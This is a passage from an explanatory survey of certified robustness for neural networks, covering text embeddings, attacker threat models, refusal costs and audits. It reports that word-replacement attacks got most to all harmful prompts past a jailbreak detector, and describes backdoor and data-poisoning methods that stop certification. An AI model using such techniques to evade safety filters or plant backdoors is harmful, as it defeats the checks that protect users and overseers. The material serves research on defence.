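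Because a vocabulary is finite, if the lower bound for one position is larger than the whole embedding space, no word in that position can change the decision. La Malfa and colleagues proved this for some film reviews, using embeddings that mainly captured whether a word was positive or negative. Such robustness is reasonable for a review of up to 100 words, since one word rarely decides the verdict. It would be a fault for "the movie was good", because replacing "good" with "bad" should change the answer.

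In *The King is Naked* (2021), two of the same researchers, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, later rejected this kind of distance as a measure of meaning. They make several objections, some more serious than others.

Almost every point in an embedding ball corresponds to no word. Suppose an embedding has just one number, with "good" at 0.5, "nice" at 0.6 and "dull" at 0.9. If the network changes its decision only between 0.53 and 0.57, the radius at "good" is 0.03. Yet no word falls in that range, and replacing "good" with "nice" doesn't change the decision. The radius is therefore too pessimistic, but a certificate still holds, because a proof that covers every point in the ball also covers the few that are words.

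The other objections are more serious. Replacing words one at a time can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but not into "an enjoyable thriller", so no word-by-word certificate covers that fair paraphrase. Embeddings also tend to place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" do. A ball around "good" may therefore include "bad", and the network is then certified to ignore the difference, which is the same failure as with the 3 that people read as a 5.

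La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose testing linguistic rules instead of distances. One rule negates a sentence, turning "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film". A network is robust to the rule if its accuracy on the rewritten sentences is no more than a small tolerance below its usual accuracy. This test is much closer to what people want from a language system. But it measures an average over generated examples, so unlike the safe radius, it doesn't guarantee that no exception exists. It also needs an "oracle", in practice a person, to decide which rewritten sentences are valid.

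### A certificate for a jailbreak detector

The gap between embeddings and words matters for filters on language models. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some systems run a small classifier over each prompt to catch jailbreaks. Thapliyal (2026) asks in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* whether such a classifier can have a certificate.

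The type of classifier studied reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. At each step, it multiplies the old summary by a matrix A and adds the new word's embedding multiplied by a matrix B. If an attacker can change each number in each embedding by up to δ, every step adds uncertainty to the summary. The uncertainty after each step is at most a times the old uncertainty plus bδ, where a is the largest row sum of absolute values in A and b is the same for B. If a is below 1, the uncertainty never exceeds bδ/(1 − a), however long the text is. If a is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the text.

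Thapliyal trained two versions on toxic comments, one with a penalty that kept a at 0.999 and one without it, where a reached 1.091. Over 64 words, the first bound comes to about 62bδ and the second to about 2,900bδ. The share of correctly classified comments with a certificate reflects the difference:

| δ | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.001 | 26% | 0.3% |

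Both budgets correspond to tiny changes in wording. Thapliyal measured how far real edits move embeddings and found that 0.0001 is well below the average effect of a typing error. A budget of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms. Thapliyal describes this comparison as a rough guide, not a guarantee about text.

These certificates are also for the toxic-comment classifier, not the jailbreak detector. The proof doesn't apply to the detector's more complicated, nonlinear design. The paper nevertheless presents certifiability as the detector's main advantage over a linear classifier applied to the average embedding, which detected harmful prompts at least as well. It mistakenly claims that this simpler detector can't be certified at any radius. The formula given earlier yields the exact radius of any linear classifier, and changing every embedding number by at most δ changes the average by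 at most δ too.

Embedding distance may reveal little about words, as the attacks on the jailbreak detector show. Nudging the embeddings of 20 plainly worded harmful prompts within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 got none of them past the detector. Replacing words got 93% of 30 such prompts through within ten steps, using only the detector's scores. With access to the weights, the word attack got all of them through. Prompts wrapped in a longer template resisted both word attacks. A replacement word can be far from the original in embedding space, so stability in a small ball offered no protection against the kind of change an attacker would make.

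### Is ℓp robustness a minimum requirement?

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the ℓp threat model can be criticised as too weak, because real attackers don't stay within a ball, and as too strong, because it lets the attacker set every input number at will. They still defend it as a minimal requirement for using a model safely where security matters, and as the foundation for robustness to other kinds of change. They also argue that nobody can formalise similarity of meaning.

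Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an "aligned" distance is at least as hard as solving the whole classification problem. A distance is aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own true class than to any input of another class. Anyone with such a distance could build a perfect classifier from one labelled example per class, by giving each new input the label of the nearest example. The linguistic rules have the same problem, since they need an oracle that can already give the right answers.

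The result rules out a perfect distance, but a certificate only needs a budget small enough that the true class stays the same within it. For such a budget, it is sound to require, at a minimum, that the network's answer stay the same too. If the answer changes when every pixel shifts by an amount nobody can see, at least one of the two answers is wrong, and evidence about rotations or paraphrases doesn't change that.

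Tramèr and colleagues nonetheless suspect that pursuing ℓp robustness may be a futile route to general robustness, and their MNIST results show that meeting the requirement can make a network worse in other ways. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because passing ℓp tests is necessary but not sufficient. A perfect classifier would pass every ℓp test within a suitable budget, but the defended networks passed because they responded too little to changes in the input. A larger radius therefore isn't always better. If the true boundary is at x₁ = 1.2, the network g should meet a requirement of 0.1 at (1, 0), and it does. Its certificate for a radius of 0.4 is equally valid, but it guarantees the wrong answer at (1.3, 0).

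## Why a certified decision is not a defended system

If a certificate is sound, describes the network in use, and has a distance and budget that suit the task, the network's decision is stable within ε. An attack on the whole system may still succeed, depending on which input the attacker starts from, whether the attacker keeps to the budget, what happens when the system refuses to answer, and what else the attacker can reach.

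### Who chooses the starting input?

Certified accuracy is an average over inputs that the attacker did not choose. The theorem that Mangal and colleagues prove about it assumes that a clean input is drawn at random and that the attacker can only perturb it. If the attacker also picks the clean input, the average no longer matters, because the attacker can choose the weakest input.

The five-input test set from earlier had a certified accuracy of 60% at a budget of 0.3. An attacker who is given one of the five inputs at random fails at least 60% of the time. An attacker who can choose the input can move (1.3, 0) to (1.6, 0) and succeed every time, or more easily submit (0, 2) unaltered, which the network already misclassifies. Against this attacker, even a certified accuracy of 99% guarantees nothing. The attacker is sure to fail only if the network correctly classifies every available starting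 input and each one has a certificate.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect even when the attacker can't tell which inputs are weak. Suppose a spam filter has 95% certified accuracy on spam, and a spammer writes 50 drafts. If the drafts resemble a random sample of spam, the chance that at least one falls in the other 5% is about 92%. A draft in that 5% may be impossible to get past the filter, because the proof may be loose. But the spammer needs only one draft that works, and can then send it to everyone.

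Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticise researchers who study defences for rarely asking where the starting input comes from. They cite earlier work on spam that distinguished spammers who must deliver one particular message from those who will deliver any message. A guarantee about small changes to a given input is relevant, at most, to the first kind of spammer.

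Sometimes an attacker has to work with a given input. Someone who wants cars to crash at one junction has to use the stop sign there, so certificates for images of that sign would be relevant. But someone who would accept a crash anywhere can look for the sign that the network handles worst.

### What limits a real attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what their input has to look like or do, and try to find a real system that matches each case.

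| What the attacker must submit | Example | Who supplies the starting input |
|---|---|---|
| An input nobody can tell from the original | none found | someone else |
| Any altered version that keeps the content | an illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match | someone else |
| Anything that looks like a real input | a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards | the attacker |
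| Anything that carries a payload | spam, or malware that still works | the attacker |
| Anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | the attacker |

The first row most closely matches a small ℓp budget, and they found no convincing example for it. Subtlety often helps attackers because a less obvious attack may go unnoticed for longer. But if a subtle change doesn't work, most attackers can make a larger one or start from something else. The people watching the stolen boxing match, for example, want the attacker to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a film of someone's television.

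Yet nearly all of the more than fifty defence papers in the survey assumed a random starting input and a change of limited ℓp size. The survey dates from 2018, so somebody may since have found an example for the first row. The argument itself doesn't depend on how good networks or verifiers are.

The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues is the stop sign. Researchers have used a lot of expertise to design stickers that make a network misread one. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather. Signs also blow down in storms, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. A self-driving car therefore needs some way to cope with a sign that its classifier misses, whether or not the classifier is certified. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that robustness to invisible changes would be worth more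 errors on ordinary signs.

Budgets can still make sense where the attacker finds it hard to change the input. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an imperfect malware classifier may be useful if it relies on features that are hard to alter. The network-intrusion detector discussed earlier is a similar case, although the limit of 5% of each measurement's range is an assumption about the sender. An attacker who exceeds that limit may even obtain a certificate for the wrong answer, like the spoofed certificates in *Breaking certified defenses*.

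### Making the system refuse

If a system returns only certified answers, an attacker can also try to make it refuse to answer. As shown earlier, an attacker within the budget can do this to any clean input whose radius is between ε and 2ε, even though they can't change the network's decision.

*Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates such attacks on leading certified defences. The weakness affects any defence that checks local robustness at the live input, even one with a complete verifier, so better verifiers won't remove it. Mangal and colleagues' case for certification, which shares four of this paper's six authors, acknowledges the problem in a footnote.

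A more powerful version begins before the network is in use. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later switches on with a trigger, such as a small mark on an image. Most backdoors produce a wrong answer. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, built backdoors that make certification fail. They considered two attackers:

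- **A dishonest supplier** controls the training. The supplier rewards the network for accurate and certifiable answers on ordinary images, and penalises it if an image with the trigger can be certified.
- **A data poisoner** can only add examples to the training set. The extra images carry the trigger and random labels, so the network can't learn a stable answer for them and its margins there are small.

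The trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner. Lorenz and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with three training methods and five ℓ∞ budgets, and added 1% poisoned images in the second attack. The table gives the share of test images certified at a budget of 0.02, whether or not the decision was correct.

| Training | Attacker | Ordinary images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
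| Standard | none | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Standard | data poisoner | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| For certification | none | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| For certification | data poisoner | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| For certification | dishonest supplier | 97.1% | 14.6% |

A buyer could not detect the problem from the ordinary images. The rows without an attacker show that the white square has no effect by itself, so this kind of attack needs access to the training data or the training process.

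Accuracy on images with the trigger also fell sharply in these runs, which a buyer would notice if they knew which trigger to test. A supplier can avoid this fall in accuracy. In a further experiment, the network correctly classified 98.6% of images with the trigger, but at a budget of 0.05 the verifier certified none of them. The abstract attributes this 95-percentage-point drop in certification to 1% of poisoned data, but the results show it only for an attacker who controls the training. The largest drop from poisoned data alone was about 85 points.

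The poisoning failed in one setting, where networks were trained for certification at a budget of 0.05 and the verifier still certified 93.6% of images with the trigger. But networks trained for certification averaged only 8.8% accuracy on such images, so many of the certified answers were wrong. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that this training method pushes a network towards large margins even when the labels are meaningless.

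The attack also worked on German traffic signs. With training for certification and a budget of 0.005, poisoned data reduced the certified share of images with the trigger from 83% to 41%. The effect was smaller on a deeper network, partly because the verifier certified fewer images to begin with. At a budget of 0.003, it certified 50% of ordinary images and 32% of those with the trigger. At 0.01, it certified no images of either kind.

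Existing defences against backdoors did little. Two of them found nothing because they look for signs that a trigger favours one class, which this trigger doesn't. A third removes units that are inactive on clean images. Removing three quarters of the units in one layer raised the share of images with the trigger that could be certified from 15.6% to 38%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary images.

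### What a refusal costs

Every refusal sends the input to a fallback. Lorenz and colleagues describe the effect with two formulas, in which a is the share of inputs that the system refuses:

- average usefulness = (1 − a) × usefulness of the network + a × usefulness of the fallback
- average cost = cost of the network + a × cost of the fallback

The first formula suits a fallback that is fast but performs worse, such as a simpler model or fixed rules, and the second suits one that performs well but is slow, such as a person. By one estimate, a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an image.

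The network in the table that was trained for certification and then poisoned refuses 2.8% of ordinary images, so people have to review 28 of every thousand. If every image carries the trigger, they have to review 662. If only one image in ten carries it, they still have to review about 91, more than three times the normal load. A company that hired reviewers based on its own tests would soon have a backlog.

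Lorenz and colleagues describe two scenarios. In one, a supplier sells a carmaker a sign classifier with a backdoor. A sticker on a sign then forces each passing car to hand control to its driver. In the other, an attacker hides a trigger in a software library that many apps use. The app store's malware detector can no longer certify its answers for those apps, so their updates all go to manual review and releases stall.

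They advise building a fallback that can handle the system's full load. They would also like a proven limit on how often an attacker can force a refusal, which would let an operator plan for the worst case.

Abstentions also complicate the reporting of results. *Robust Privacy* (2026) tests whether certified robustness protects privacy as well, using attacks that try to reconstruct private information from a model's answers or train a copy of the model on them. The paper counts abstentions when it reports certified radii, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. When it tests the attacks, it makes the classifier answer every time, since an attack might otherwise fail only because the classifier abstained. A low attack success rate on a certified system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the system answered.

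### Should a system publish its radii?

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, found that an operator who displays a certified radius beside each answer, to show users how far they can rely on it, can help an attacker. The radius marks out a region that contains no class change, so the attacker doesn't have to search there.

In tests on smoothed classifiers, an attack that uses this information usually changed the decision with a smaller alteration than other attacks needed. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the median ℓ2 change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the next best attack. The comparison is less clear on ImageNet because each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded. At the same noise level, this attack succeeded on 63% of images and a standard gradient attack on 82%.

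None of this breaks a certificate, because all the successful alterations lie outside the certified ball. A published radius therefore helps only an attacker who can go beyond it. Defenders can also use the size of a successful alteration as an upper bound on the true radius. On CIFAR-10, the alterations were typically 56% larger than the certified radius, which leaves far less doubt about the true radius than the factor of 200 for the handwritten 4.

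Cullen, Liu and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted class. If the system also reports class probabilities, anyone who knows the noise level can use the smoothing formula to calculate the radius from them. An attacker could also train a substitute network to estimate the radii, but that takes more effort. They leave it to later work to measure how much protection the restriction provides. In their 2025 position paper, discussed earlier, they likewise say that only people with trusted access should see radii.

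Restricting access to the radii fits poorly with the principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute the radii directly. The restriction is still worthwhile against weaker attackers, but an operator shouldn't rely on it. The operator's own staff and auditors also need the radii to judge the system.

### Attacks that a test-time radius does not cover

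The maximal safe radius describes what happens when someone alters an input to a finished network. Some attacks work differently:

- **Poisoned training data.** The attacker corrupts the examples from which the network learns, and the certificate then accurately describes a corrupted network.
- **Backdoors.** The trigger can be far larger than the budget, so certificates for clean images don't rule out a change of decision when it appears.
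- **Model theft.** The attacker copies the network by submitting ordinary inputs and recording the answers, with no need to change any decision.

Adding the white square to a digit turns 16 black pixels white, which is an ℓ2 change of 4 and an ℓ∞ change of 1, the largest possible. A certificate for the clean digit at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 therefore doesn't cover the digit with the square.

Certificates against poisoning also exist, but they bound a different quantity. In *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) certify how far an attacker can alter the training data, in ℓp distance, before the trained network becomes unsafe. They treat training as a system that moves from one set of weights to the next, and use a barrier certificate, a tool from control theory. In its usual form, this is a function that is negative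 at the start, positive in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system runs, so a system that starts safe can never become unsafe.

Taheri and colleagues learn the barrier from a finite number of poisoned training runs, so the resulting radius holds with a stated level of confidence, not with certainty. A radius of 0.1 for training data is also not comparable to a radius of 0.1 for a test input, because the first concerns the data used to train the whole network and the second concerns one decision of a network whose weights are fixed. Taheri and colleagues say their framework can also certify against test-time attacks, but someone who needs both guarantees still has to prove both.

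### Where certificates still help

The history of uncertified defences is a good argument for certificates. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three papers showed to be less robust than their designers had reported. They also describe a warning sign in published results called hardness inversion, where a defence appears more robust against a strong attacker than against a weak one. This can't be right, because the strong attacker could always copy the weak one. The usual explanation is that the tester's attack got stuck.

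A sound certificate avoids this problem because it does not depend on any attack. This is why Mangal and colleagues see certification as the way out of the "cat-and-mouse game". Their claim, which is about attackers bounded in ℓp distance, is correct.

Mangal and colleagues also infer that better robustness in a vision network could make the whole system safer. They cite two studies of machines that steer by camera, by Calinescu and colleagues in 2022 and by Păsăreanu and colleagues in 2023, which found that a more accurate vision network can support a stronger formal proof that the whole system is safe. Calinescu's group also observed that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where their decisions are locally robust.

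To see how a controller might use the second finding, suppose that 90% of camera images pass a robustness check, and that the network is right on 99% of those but only 80% of the rest. A car that acts on every decision acts on a wrong decision for 2.9% of images. A car that slows down whenever the check fails reduces this to 0.9%, but slows down for 10% of images. The check then indicates how far to trust the network, and a safety engineer can use the error rates for images that pass and fail in a calculation about the whole car.

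This evidence is encouraging but limited. The link between robustness and accuracy is a correlation, and the safety gain in the studies comes through accuracy. The error rates in such a calculation also come from ordinary driving, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can make them wrong. Mangal and colleagues say that whether a robust model makes the larger system safe is relatively unexplored.

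Because certification is resource-intensive, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for settings where safety or security is critical, and less demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere. They also expect safety assurance to need regulated processes and clear accountability as well as proofs.

### The charge of "security theatre"

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Much of their argument is that words such as "certified", "guarantee" and "defence" suggest to non-specialists that a model is safe from attack. Someone who believes this may see no need for other protection, and may end up worse off than with an uncertified model that nobody trusted.

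They agree that partial protection is better than none, but they worry that the false confidence will outweigh the benefit. They also reject the excuse that the research is only for technical users at this stage, because specialists pass results on to managers and customers who don't know the limits.

The position paper doesn't measure how people react to the word "certified". It compares certification with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that companies can use as advertising, and calls for studies of what users expect from certificates. Kwiatkowska and Zhang mention people's natural tendency to overtrust automation, which makes it plausible that they would overtrust certified systems too. But Mangal and colleagues observe that certified defences are not widely adopted, so for now the harm is mostly a prediction about what would happen if they were.

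The two papers disagree less about what a certificate proves than about how much good it does. Cullen, Montague and colleagues want authors to describe certificates as limited assurances, tied to a particular threat model, perturbation bound and data distribution. Mangal and colleagues' theorems already have that form. For the network g at the input (1, 0), both groups should be able to accept a statement like this:

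*This version of g gives class A to every input less than 0.4 from (1, 0) in ℓ∞ distance. The proof does not establish that A is correct or that nobody has altered the input.*

For a test set, the equivalent statement would be that at least 60% of inputs from the tested distribution stay correctly classified if an attacker moves each by at most 0.3, provided no such move changes the true class. Neither statement implies the unqualified claim that g "is protected against adversarial attacks". Cullen, Montague and colleagues would also want guidance on interpreting the radius. A user can conclude very little from a radius of 2 without knowing whether other clean inputs typically lie 20 units away or all lie within 2.

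The groups would still differ on what to do with a live result. Mangal and colleagues would return a certified answer as unaffected by any attacker within the budget. Cullen, Montague and colleagues think a system can reliably act only on a missing certificate, which might prompt a closer look. An operator with good reason to believe that attackers will stay within the budget can follow the first policy. Otherwise the second is safer, although an attacker who can force refusals can also produce as many missing certificates as the operator can investigate.

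### Certificates in standards and audits

Meeting general standards for risk management takes more than a proof. Cullen, Montague and colleagues cite ISO/IEC 27001:2022, an international standard for information security, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Under both, governance is continuous work that involves monitoring and assessing many kinds of risk. A certificate is one piece of evidence in that work, alongside access controls, human review and incident records.

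According to Lorenz and colleagues, European Union guidelines and legislation reflect the combination of a model, a verifier and a fallback. In their self-driving example, the EU rules proposed at the time called for a human to take over if the system's reliability could not be guaranteed. A carmaker relying on this arrangement would need evidence about the fallback as well as the network, because an attacker can control how often drivers have to take over.

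Cullen, Montague and colleagues suggest that a small organisation may be able to satisfy an auditor just by recording its certificates. This could produce the theatre they warn about, because a folder of valid proofs can look complete without any evidence that attackers will stay within the perturbation budget. A more useful record would name the network version and the software that runs it, explain what keeps attackers within that budget, and include the refusal rate under attack. It would also need updating whenever someone retrains the network, because the old proofs apply only to the old weights.
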